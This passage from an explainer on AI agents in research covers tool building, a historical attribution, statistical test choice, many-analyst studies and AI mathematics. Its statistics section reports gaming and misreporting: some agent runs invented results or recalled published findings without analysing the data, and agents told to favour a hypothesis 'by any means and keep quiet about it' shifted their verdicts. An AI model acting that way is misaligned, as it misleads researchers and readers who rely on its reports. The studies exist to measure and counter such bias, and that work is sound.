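Di and colleagues also report that agents using the finished tools completed 84.0% of a set of scientific tasks. The 1,580 tools came from all 122 repositories. Human engineers had finished the ones that ToolRosella couldn't convert, so the 84.0% reflects their work as well as the software's. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether the answers were correct, and people reviewed the ambiguous cases.

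In a further experiment, Di and colleagues gave the same tools to three other agent systems and left the rest of each system unchanged. OpenClaw's success rate rose from 1.3% to 77.9%, and the other two rose from around 20% to over 80%. The lack of tools had evidently limited these agents more than poor planning had. But the tasks came from the same subfields as the repositories, so the toolkit suited them well. The experiment doesn't show how often an agent would find the right repository for a task that nobody had prepared for.

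### Building a new tool

If no existing program fits, the agent can write one. It did so on a small scale in the bus-line run, when the model wrote a script to match schools by their code numbers. As in repair, the agent writes the code, runs it, reads the error message and revises. But it has no existing program to check the new one's output against. It can write its own tests, though if the model has misunderstood the task, the tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding.

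*AInsteinBench* (2025), a set of programming tasks from ByteDance and Princeton University, avoids that problem by using tests the agent did not write. Most of its tasks are real corrections to six large scientific programs, in fields such as quantum chemistry and fluid dynamics. For some of the other tasks, the researchers removed a component from the Einstein Toolkit, which simulates the behaviour of gravity and spacetime, and asked agents to write it again from the documentation and the remaining code.

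The agents could fix isolated bugs, but they had trouble with changes that affected several files at once and with keeping the science correct. For example, a simulation of moving molecules may have to conserve energy. If a change to the code makes the total energy creep upwards, the program can still run to the end without an error message, and only a test written by someone who knew about the conservation law would fail. These were 2025 models, and models have since become considerably better at programming. However, a loop of running and repairing code is worst at removing errors that produce no message.

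### Instruments that only have a screen

Some laboratory equipment has no software interface to wrap as a tool. The manufacturer supplies a closed-source program with windows, buttons and live images, and publishes no way for other software to send it commands. *Owl·AuraID 1.0* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that operates such instruments through the screen, as a technician would. The agent uses mouse clicks and similar actions, and sees how the screen has changed after each one.

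Deng and colleagues argue that for many instruments, having an agent use the on-screen controls is better than trying to build a programming interface, because ordinary laboratories rarely have engineers to write and maintain one. The work is also visual, since an operator of an electron microscope looks at the live image and adjusts the settings until the image is good enough. A wrong click can waste a sample or an afternoon on an expensive machine, so mistakes do more harm here than in the office software on which developers usually test such agents.

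Owl-AuraID keeps what it has learned as "skills", which are either procedures for operating a particular instrument or scripts for analysing the data. With robots to handle the samples, the system covers ten categories of instrument, though this count doesn't show how often a run succeeds. Experts demonstrated the operating procedures, although Deng and colleagues describe the system as able to work with any instrument software. It is good evidence that an agent can do without a programming interface, but weaker evidence that it could teach itself to use an unfamiliar instrument.

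### How errors compound, and what repair changes

To get its walking distances, the agent must find a routing program, install it, download a street map, match each school to a point on the map and calculate the routes. Suppose that each of these five steps has a 90% chance of success, and that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely. The whole job then succeeds with probability

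0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

An agent that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time delivers correct distances only 59% of the time. Some steps succeed less often than that. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) mentions an independent evaluation of The AI Scientist in which coding errors ruined 42% of the experiments.

Testing each step and retrying failures makes the whole job more likely to succeed. Suppose a test catches every failed step and the agent gets one more try, again with a 90% chance of success. A step now fails only if both tries fail, so it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99, and the five-step job succeeds with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

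Real tests miss things. If the test catches only half of the failures, each step succeeds with probability

0.9 + (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.945

and the job with probability 0.945⁵, or about 75%. A second try fixes most of the failures that the test catches, so about nine in ten of those that remain are failures it missed. Most of the failed runs would therefore end with distances that look fine. The agent might have put a school on the wrong side of the river, and the routing program would still return a number.

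The calculation also assumes that the second try is as likely to work as the first. The ToolRosella figures suggest otherwise. If each of the three repair rounds had given every remaining repository the same 33.6% chance as the first pass, the total would have reached

1 − (1 − 0.336)⁴ ≈ 0.81

The actual total was 61.5%. The first round added 15.6 percentage points, and the next two together added 12.3. The easy repositories work early, so later rounds go to the harder ones, where a second try often fails for the same reason as the first. Extra rounds also take time and money, which agents do not always use well.

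### An unsigned sketchbook

For a historian, the resources are mostly documents. *Generative AI and History in 2025*, an essay by a historian, reports that language models were extremely poor at finding sources at the end of 2024 and often returned links to ones that didn't exist, but were far better a year later.

In autumn 2026 Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, used OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra to try to identify the artist of an unsigned sketchbook in Yale's Beinecke Library, a search he considered impossible. He had early access to the model and published his own account as *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (2026). The sketchbook's 84 pages include 34 drawings and watercolours of a journey in 1808 from Montreal to Fort William, a trading post on Lake Superior, and back. Hundreds of boats and canoes travelled that route every year, so the artist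 could have been any of thousands of people. Humphries had come across the book in 2022 and spent many hours on it without success.

Antena 3's *Noul model OpenAi, GPT-6.2 Astra, a rezolvat un mister istoric*, a Romanian report, gives the text of Humphries's prompt. He supplied images from the book, told the model where the book was and how he had found it, and mentioned two names he had wondered about, Kendall and Berczy, both of which were wrong. After 22 minutes the model named Louis-Guy-Charles-Guillaume de Rohan-Chabot, a French viscount who had fled the Revolution and become a British officer. Humphries had never heard of him and at first thought the answer was too unlikely to be right.

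According to unwire.hk's *教授稱 GPT-6.2 Astra 22 分鐘追查匿名素描本 作者或是法國子爵* (2026), which reconstructs the search from Humphries' blog, the model first used the three dated drawings to rule out Kendall and Berczy. It then went through the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur merchant, and a volume of letters published about a century ago. Frobisher noted on 6 June 1808 that Chabot had left Lachine, near Montreal, according to Centrum.cz's *Historici pátrali roky, ChatGPT měl jasno za 22 minut. Rozhodl jediný zápis*. One of the drawings, dated two days later, shows the Chaudière Falls, further along the route.

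The model also found a way to check its answer. A footnote in Juliette Reboul's 2014 dissertation on noble families in exile after the French Revolution mentioned a travel diary by Chabot. The model reported that Cleveland State University had the diary on microfilm. Specialists in the fur trade would have had little reason to read that dissertation.

Humphries ordered scans of the microfilm. The handwriting matched the captions in the sketchbook, and the route matched the dated drawings. In the diary entry for 18 June 1808, Chabot wrote that he had made a sketch, and described the view of Fort St. Joseph that appears in the book. This is strong evidence, and it came from a document that figured in the first guess only as a footnote reference. The diary is also a discovery in itself, because almost no specialists knew of its roughly 162 pages on the life of fur traders.

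Humphries compared the handwriting himself, though, and nobody has published an independent check. *GPT-6.2 Astra раскрыла автора рисунков 1808 года* (2026) notes that Yale's catalogue still lists the artist as unknown. There is also some doubt about the search. Qubit's *Nemcsak a matematikát, a történettudományt is forradalmasítja a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian report, says the model cited the footnote when Humphries asked it afterwards how it had got there. Such an explanation may not match what the model did. If it is wrong, we know less about how the agent searches, but the diary supports the attribution just as well.

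Humphries later gave the task to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which named Chabot after about 35 minutes but didn't find the diary. So a model could arrive at the name without the footnote. The second model's agreement adds only a little support for Chabot, since both models could read the same public documents and might have made the same mistake.

Humphries has given two seemingly contradictory answers about whether a person could have done the search. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes* quotes him as thinking it unlikely that a human could replicate it. But unwire.hk reports that he told an interviewer a human scholar could do the same detective work. The documents contain hundreds of names, and checking them all by hand would take years, which few people would spend on a little-known sketchbook. Both answers make sense if the agent's advantage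 was that it could do a tedious search quickly.

Humphries did more of the work himself than the subtitle of his post suggests, which describes the model as able to research open historical problems autonomously "from end to end". He chose the problem, supplied the images, ordered the microfilm and compared the handwriting. The model found the sources, formed the hypothesis and proposed the test that could have refuted it, which is still a lot for 22 minutes.

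### Whether a resource is suitable, and whether the agent may use it

Chabot's diary was the right document, and Humphries knew enough to confirm it. In other cases, an agent finds something that works but is wrong for the job. The routing program in the bus-line study might install without errors but use a street map from before the town built a footbridge. Every distance for the schools across the river would be wrong, and testing the software would not reveal the error.

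The two incompatible ingredients in the chemistry project by Google and Molecule.one were a similar case, since the robots could dispense both without trouble. Choosing ingredients well was valuable in that project, where the finished method uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative, according to Inc. Russia.

In a subtler example from Di and colleagues, ToolRosella assembled public programs that predict outcomes and estimate causes, then ran them on patient records to study strokes. The results included well-known risks such as age and high blood pressure, but also marital status and type of employment. Di and colleagues suggest that the last two might act indirectly, through stress or living conditions. But a program for causal analysis will return an estimate for marital status even if the records can't support one, so the fact that it ran correctly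 is no reason to believe the estimate.

Permissions are a separate problem, because code from a public repository may read files it shouldn't or run commands the user never intended. Di and colleagues acknowledge that their tests show only that a tool works, not that it stays within its permissions. They recommend confining each tool to certain folders and asking the user before any call with serious consequences, but they did not systematically evaluate the risks.

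Agents sometimes exceed their permissions, but often the problem is that nothing marks where those permissions end. The agent in the bus-line run requested the pupils' individual records, was refused, and changed its plan. If a careless official had left a copy on an open server, the same request would have succeeded. The file would have contained exactly the data needed to answer the analyst's question, and the download would have produced no error message.

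## What happens when agents run the statistics

Current agents can easily run statistical software. In the bus-line run, the model wrote a script, got one error, and produced its table on the next attempt. Telling whether the table supports the conclusion is harder.

### The wrong test, run correctly

Most statistical tests produce a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The calculation relies on assumptions about the data, but the program prints a p-value even when they are false.

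*Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) examines how well agents choose a statistical test. It introduces P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks from economics papers, biology papers and biostatistics teaching material. Each task gives the agent a question, a data file and a description of the data, but no method. The agent must choose a test, run it, report the p-value and state whether the result is significant. The correct answers come from rerunning the reference analyses, and experts audited every task.

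One task was to determine whether the number of mutations in a tumour sample is related to the sample's purity. The data contain a few extreme values. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 detected them but fitted a straight line anyway, and reported a highly significant relationship that came from those points. A test that uses only the ranks of the values shows no significant relationship.

The table gives average success rates for a single attempt. For this work, the researchers trained Fisher-R1 from Qwen2.5-Coder, a small model.

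| Model | Easy tasks: right conclusion | Easy tasks: accurate p-value too | Hard tasks: right conclusion | Hard tasks: accurate p-value too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
| Fisher-R1-14B | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |

An answer counts as accurate if it is close enough to the reference p-value. If the reference is 0.04, for example, 0.03 counts but 0.01 doesn't. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.4 reached the right conclusion only slightly more often than it would have by tossing a coin. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these percentages may be out of date.

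The researchers trained Fisher-R1 on 8,642 practice tasks that used simulated data, so each task had a known answer. The model first imitated worked analyses from another model, then practised with a reward that depended mainly on how close its p-value was to the correct one. Much of the improvement came from fewer operational failures. In a check of the smaller version, these fell from 185 of 425 runs to 36, while wrong choices of method fell only from 50 to 29.

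Some answers that P-Bench marks as inaccurate may be reasonable. The paper acknowledges that several tests can be defensible for the same task, but the score compares each p-value with that of a single reference analysis.

### Thirty-two analyses of one bus line

Analytic choices are the defensible decisions in a data analysis that can change its result. The bus-line study has at least five:

- whether "near" means within 800 metres of a stop or within a kilometre
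- whether to measure in a straight line or along the streets
- whether to include the two schools that merged
- whether to count every school equally or in proportion to its pupils
- whether to compare single terms or whole years

Each of the five choices has two options, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible analyses. The agent's result of 0.8 points came from one of them. If the other 31 give results ranging from −0.3 to 1.5, a reader who sees only the 0.8 will be too confident in it.

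Trying several analyses also makes false positives more likely. Suppose the bus line affects nothing, and the agent tests ten unrelated outcomes at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

With 32 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive would be 81%. The 32 bus-line analyses use much of the same data, so their results tend to agree and the real figure is lower, but still above 5%. A standard correction is to divide the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, the threshold becomes 0.005, and the chance of a false positive drops back to about 5%. But this only works if someone knows how many tests the agent ran. P-Bench, which covers one hypothesis at a time, doesn't measure whether agents make such corrections.

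Even an honest analyst can have this problem after running only one test. If she chose the test after looking at the data, and would have chosen a different one had the data looked different, her p-value is too low. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this the garden of forking paths.

### How much human teams disagree

Human researchers disagree a good deal when they analyse the same data. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known project in which 29 teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they did, and the other nine did not.

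In another project, led by Nate Breznau, 73 teams used international survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

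Analysts can therefore differ in method, estimate or interpretation without differing in the other two. For example, two teams might use different methods and get the same estimate, or get the same estimate and disagree about what it means.

Researchers have also disagreed about how much the teams' beliefs mattered. The original analysis found no strong link between the teams' prior beliefs and their results, but George Borjas and Breznau later re-analysed the project and found that teams who wanted stricter immigration laws tended to report more negative effects.

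### How much agents disagree

Repeated runs of an agent also produce different conclusions, even with the same data and question. Bertran and colleagues ran four models on three datasets: the red cards, a trial of whether AI help changes how long programmers take, and US election surveys on television news and political views. They fixed the quantity every agent had to estimate, so the agents couldn't disagree by measuring different things. The agents still reached opposite conclusions, and in the television data even the direction of the estimated effect varied.

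These results come from 4,946 runs, of which an AI auditor passed 3,303. The auditor read the full record of each run because some pilot runs had invented their results and others had recalled the published finding without analysing the data. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four models under test. It rejected fewer of its own model's runs than of any other's, and the experiment can't show whether it favoured those runs or they were better.

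When agents analyze the same data, one or two choices of method often account for most of the disagreement between their results. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports a pilot in which 150 Claude agents tested six hypotheses on the same New York Stock Exchange data. For four of the hypotheses, the middle half of the estimates spanned more than three standard errors, where a standard error measures how much one estimate would vary if the data were sampled again. A single choice, such as how to measure trading volume, explained up to 95% of the variation in estimates for a hypothesis. In such cases, debating that choice is more useful than averaging the 150 estimates.

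Alizadeh and colleagues made the closest comparison with people by giving agents the immigration data from Breznau's project. They ran two software agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, 20 times each with each of three prompts, for a total of 120 runs. In every run, the agent had to write a plan before analysing anything. They compared the agents with 20 of the 73 human teams, drawn at random.

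With the neutral prompt, Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run. Codex fitted 18, about as many as a human team. None of the agents' models matched any of the sampled human models on all 174 decisions that the researchers coded. The estimates were still similar. In all three groups, most were not statistically distinguishable from zero, although the agents' estimates differed from the human ones on some outcomes, especially the score that combined all the policies. The conclusions were similar too. Two of Claude Code's 20 runs supported the hypothesis, as did three of Codex's and eight of 72 human teams.

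This is good evidence that agents don't all settle on a single method, but twenty runs of one model are not equivalent to twenty teams. A quarter of the sampled human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with two Claude Code runs and one Codex run. Thirty-two of the coded decisions appeared in the human teams' models but in neither agent's. If every run leaves out the same countries for the same reason, their agreement is weak evidence that leaving them out was right.

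### Beliefs and instructions

Researchers have also tried to push agents towards a particular answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Code one of two opposing beliefs on each of four questions. The questions were about immigration and welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. On immigration, for instance, half the agents received a paragraph describing them as scientists who wanted much tougher laws, and half received one describing the opposite view. All were told to analyse the data rigorously.

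Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, looked at the results after each round, and then chose one of its 100 models to report. On immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each extra percentage point of immigrants in the population. Among 42 human teams with a stated view, the difference was 2.8 points. The agent groups' estimates also diverged on the other three questions.

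The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round but diverged as the agents saw more results. Analyses that used the total number of immigrants tended to give negative effects, while those that used the yearly flow tended to give positive ones, and the pro-immigration agents used the flow more often. Choosing a final model widened the gap. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures so that no real relationship remained, the groups still differed by 0.8 points, which must have come from the agents' choices.

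Alizadeh and colleagues tried something similar on the same survey and found almost no effect. When they told agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, the average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both agents. Verdicts in favour of the hypothesis rose from two to five out of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance. Bertran and colleagues also found that describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

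Direct instructions had a larger effect. Bertran and colleagues told some agents to search for the analysis that most favoured the hypothesis, and told others to do so by any means and keep quiet about it. Depending on the dataset, the share of runs supporting the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the strongest instruction than under the sceptical prompt. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest instruction and 23% of the neutral ones. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in support for the hypothesis but didn't eliminate it.

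Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code and Codex to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. The share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%, though its estimates barely changed. Codex's share rose only from 15% to 25%.

| Study | What each run reported | When the agent saw results | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of an instruction to find support |
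|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | One main estimate and a verdict | As it worked | Modest change in verdicts | Large change in verdicts, smaller p-values on two datasets |
| Miao and colleagues | One model chosen from 100 | After each of ten rounds | Estimates moved apart | Not part of the experiment |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | All its estimates and a verdict | After writing a plan | Almost no change in estimates | Large change in Claude Code's verdicts, little in its estimates |

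### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the researchers counted different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, whereas Miao and colleagues used the one the agent chose to report. Suppose two agents each run all 32 bus-line analyses, and one reports the highest figure while the other reports the lowest. Their averages would be identical even though their reports contradict each other.

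This also weakens the conclusion of Alizadeh and colleagues that bias enters through interpretation, not estimation. Claude Code submitted every estimate, so its verdict was the only place it could favour the hypothesis. If it had been limited to one headline number, the same instruction might well have changed that number. The smaller p-values in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues are some evidence for this.

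The experiments also differed in how much an agent's belief could affect its analysis. In the immigration experiment where beliefs made almost no difference, agents wrote their plans before seeing any results. Their prompt forbade them to tune the results and told them that an earlier study had found no general effect. The agents that diverged had ten chances to react to their results. Their prompts told them to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible, and every round began with a reminder of their perspective, although Miao and colleagues describe the prompts as stating only a belief. These instructions were stronger than a single opening sentence, but still far from an order to cheat.

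The filters also differed in how much of the work they covered. The auditor read whole transcripts, so it could see an agent hunting for a favourable result. The reviewers in the experiment with opposing beliefs saw only a summary of the final analysis, much as a journal's readers would. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160 analyses. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and for 31 of these, most of the experts assigned found no major error. The experts agreed only weakly with each other, so a pass from any one of them is weak evidence.

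Miao and colleagues got similar gaps with Codex, and again when they fixed the quantity to estimate, which makes some other explanations less likely. However, the three experiments used different models, and none varied only the search or only the reminders. The best reading is that a belief alone has little effect when an agent commits to a plan first, but can have a large effect when the agent sees many results and reports one.

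In the comparison by Alizadeh and colleagues, human teams with anti-immigration views had slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams, but two of 24 teams in each group supported the hypothesis. The teams' beliefs showed in their estimates but not in their verdicts, while the instruction to find support showed in Claude Code's verdicts but not in its estimates. The human teams weren't told to find support, so the experiment can't show whether people would have resisted that instruction better than Claude Code did.

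### Reporting many runs together

One remedy is to report the whole range of analyses, which agents have made cheap to run. Each run in the experiment by Miao and colleagues took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. But researchers can just as cheaply rerun an agent until it gives the answer they want and delete the other runs, so the remedy works only if they keep a record of every run. Bertran and colleagues also recommend publishing the exact prompts, which would show whether an agent was told to search for supporting evidence.

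Miao and colleagues propose a number for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. They call it the m-value:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result as low or lower) and (share with a result as high or higher)

If the agent reported the highest of the 32 bus-line results, and there were no ties, m would be 2 × 1/32, or about 0.06. If eight of the 32 results were at least as high as the reported one, m would be 2 × 8/32, or 0.5. Unlike a p-value, which reflects how the result would vary with new data and the same analysis, an m-value reflects how it varies across different analyses of the same data.

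The researchers had agents analyze the immigration question, which produced 4,392 analyses that passed review and cost about $100. Of 897 analyses by human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams' results were typical of the agents'. The researchers see this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people make choices agents don't, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never produced.

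An unusual analysis may also be the best one. Few agents would measure walking distance along the streets, because that requires installing a routing program, so a study that did might get a low m-value for being more careful. A low m-value shows that a result depends on unusual choices, but someone still has to judge whether those choices were good.

### Fixing the plan first

Researchers have long tried to limit their own freedom by publishing a plan before they analyse the data. For an agent, the plan should cover interpretation as well as method. In the bus-line study, the rule might be to conclude that the line helped only if attendance rose by at least 0.5 points more at nearby schools and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. A program could then apply the rule without using the model to interpret the result.

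The rules that Claude Code wrote for itself gave less protection. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans contained a rule for reaching a verdict, and none of those runs supported the hypothesis. When Claude Code was told to find support, only eight of 20 plans had a rule, which Alizadeh and colleagues offer as the main reason for the change in verdicts. But 18 of these 20 runs supported the hypothesis, including at least six of the eight with a rule, so the missing rules can't be the whole explanation. One agent chose a counting rule after seeing the results, and another described a result with a p-value of 0.10 as support.

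A person should therefore write the rule, or at least approve it, before the agent opens the data. This can still fail if someone has already run the agent privately to see which plan gives the best result. The safest plan is one for data that don't exist yet, such as next year's attendance.

### Independent re-analysis

Another analyst can also check the finished work. Rerunning the original code is the easiest check but the least informative, because it repeats every questionable choice. Alizadeh and colleagues asked agents to reproduce 72 published figures from an earlier immigration study. With the original code, the agents reproduced all but one, which was apparently a misprint. With only a description of the methods, they almost never matched the exact numbers, but Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of the figures and Codex for 78%. The paper had left out some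 details, including how to treat a value that meant "no answer" in the income data.

Agents can show which undocumented choices in an analysis affect its result. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the published description of one human team's red-card analysis and let them choose the details it left out. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, so the unstated details made little difference in that case.

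The second analyst should have different habits from the first. Another run of the same model may leave out the same countries or misread the same variable, and a second model may share some of those habits. A human expert has different habits but still works with the same data. For the bus line, the best check would be to study another town that opened a similar line, settling the definition of "near" and the rule for success before anyone looks at that town's registers.

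## When a conclusion counts as new

An estimate can withstand every re-analysis and still add nothing to what people know. Suppose the figure of 0.8 points for the bus line holds up, but the analyst then finds it in a pamphlet the transport department printed last spring. The conclusion was new to her and the agent, but other people already knew it.

Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, built her account of creativity around this distinction in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She called an idea psychologically creative if it was new to the mind that came up with it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, nobody had come up with it before. Similarly, an AI system's result can be new to the world or, if it is a rediscovery, new only to the system.

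It is hard to tell whether a conclusion is new to a language model, because the model is trained on a large part of the published literature and has no record of what that included. If it reproduces an argument from a forgotten paper, nothing in the output shows that the argument is a copy.

A new result may also be wrong, trivial or impossible to follow. The product of two random forty-digit numbers is almost certainly new and correct, but nobody needs it. These qualities are easiest to separate in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof, and people can then argue about whether it is new and whether it matters. In the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme, nobody yet knows what the enzyme does, so it is hard to say what anyone has discovered.

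### Ten problems that someone had already solved

Much of the evidence comes from the questions of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand of them. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website and marks each as open or solved.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this a dramatic misinterpretation, The Decoder reported. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published work he had missed. OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of their posts.

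The search was still useful, since the answers were scattered across papers that often used different terms for the same thing. The mathematician Terence Tao saw literature searches as the most immediate use of AI in his field. But the announcement credited GPT-5 with reaching new conclusions, when it had found papers that already contained the answers.

### Seven hundred problems, five new answers

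Two months later, Feng, Trinh and colleagues at Google DeepMind were more careful with the same website. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), they gave Aletheia, a research agent built on the model Gemini Deep Think, all 700 problems then listed as open. Aletheia's checking stage, which reads proofs in ordinary language, kept 212 answers as possibly correct.

Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of them. They found fundamental flaws in 137. Another 50 were correct answers to a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask. Sometimes Aletheia had picked the wrong one of two accepted definitions, and sometimes a slip in the website's wording, or in Erdős's own, had made the problem far too easy. That left 13 correct answers to the intended problems, which Feng and colleagues divided into four groups:

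- In five cases, Aletheia found that the literature already contained a solution.
- In three, it worked out a solution that people later found in the literature.
- In three, it gave the first known answer to one part of a problem.
- In two, it gave the first known answer to the whole problem.

The three rediscoveries show how hard it is to establish that a result is new to the system. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's logs and saw no sign that it had looked up the published solutions. But the model might have absorbed them in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". One of the three problems is a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

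Finding out whether a solution was new to the world took more work than checking whether it was correct. The team at one point counted nine new solutions, but the count fell to five as they searched further and consulted outside experts, and it could fall again. One problem had already been answered in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question.

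The experts also judged the importance of the five new solutions. None would have made a research paper by itself, and some were at the level of a graduate student exercise. Mathematicians later helped develop the most interesting one into a paper. Feng and colleagues suspect that people had found many of these answers years ago and never bothered to publish them.

### From reproduction to recombination

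AI systems solved harder problems in 2026. In May, OpenAI announced that one of them had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had written many papers on the conjecture. An amateur also solved an Erdős problem with ChatGPT.

Successes alone don't show how often such attempts succeed. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao listed four weaknesses in the evidence. Companies announce successes but not failures. They often leave out how many attempts they made and what those attempts cost. Outsiders can't tell how much mathematicians guided the system, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

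In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a test they designed for Epoch AI, a research organisation, to deal with these weaknesses. Bloom, who had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark, chose 68 open conjectures from it whose solutions would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found them. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet connection or human help, but it had a stored library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

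GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. The computing cost more than $220,000, including 172 completed but failed attempts at 56 other conjectures.

One of the three extra solutions settled a question from 1931, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum. The set 1, 2, 4 and 8 has this property, and so does the set 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. In the second set, the largest number is 7/16 of 2⁴. The best earlier constructions got the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can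 be as small as you like if the set is large enough. The attempt cost $405, so it doesn't count towards the benchmark score.

A model can't copy out a complete solution to an open problem, but it can still use a great deal of existing work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a range that starts with reproducing a solution from the training data and moves towards applying or recombining known results in ways that can amount to real research. Solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and a small, overlooked change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. Experts need time to place a solution on this range, and they have only begun to do so with these five.

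Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts, and on a first reading these contained three distinct arguments. A model that had memorised a single unpublished solution would probably have repeated it, so the variety is modest evidence that Astra worked the answers out.

### What a Lean proof establishes

Epoch's test checks Lean proofs with a program called Comparator, which accepts a submission only if its theorem is identical to the trusted version, including every definition it depends on. The proof may use only Lean's standard axioms and can't contain the placeholder that Lean allows for unfinished steps. Comparator then runs the whole proof through Lean's core checking program again, because a submission could have tampered with the first check.

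If the proof passes, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the checker has a bug. Someone still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. For example, Lean's subtraction for the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. A theorem stated carelessly with this subtraction may be true in Lean but have little to do with ordinary arithmetic.

A Lean proof also doesn't show that an accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, tested this with a claim from school algebra, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof, which factorised the expression as

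(x − 1)(x + 1)²

At x = 0, this product is −1, but the original expression is 1. When they asked Astra for the argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the proof, and a user who saw only that result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text into Lean, because prose is ambiguous. A careful person can still compare one paper with its Lean code.

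Lean can't show whether a theorem is new, because it doesn't search the literature and only a tiny proportion of published mathematics exists in Lean. It also can't show whether a theorem is interesting or help anyone understand why it is true.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a fluid that starts out smooth always stays smooth under these equations. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each problem. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its system had produced a proof that the answer is no. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can form a shrinking vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. Two of the four official versions of the problem allow such a force, so a proof of this kind is enough to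 settle the problem.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff gave groups of agents different versions of the question, asking some to prove that the flow stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and reached it 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean.

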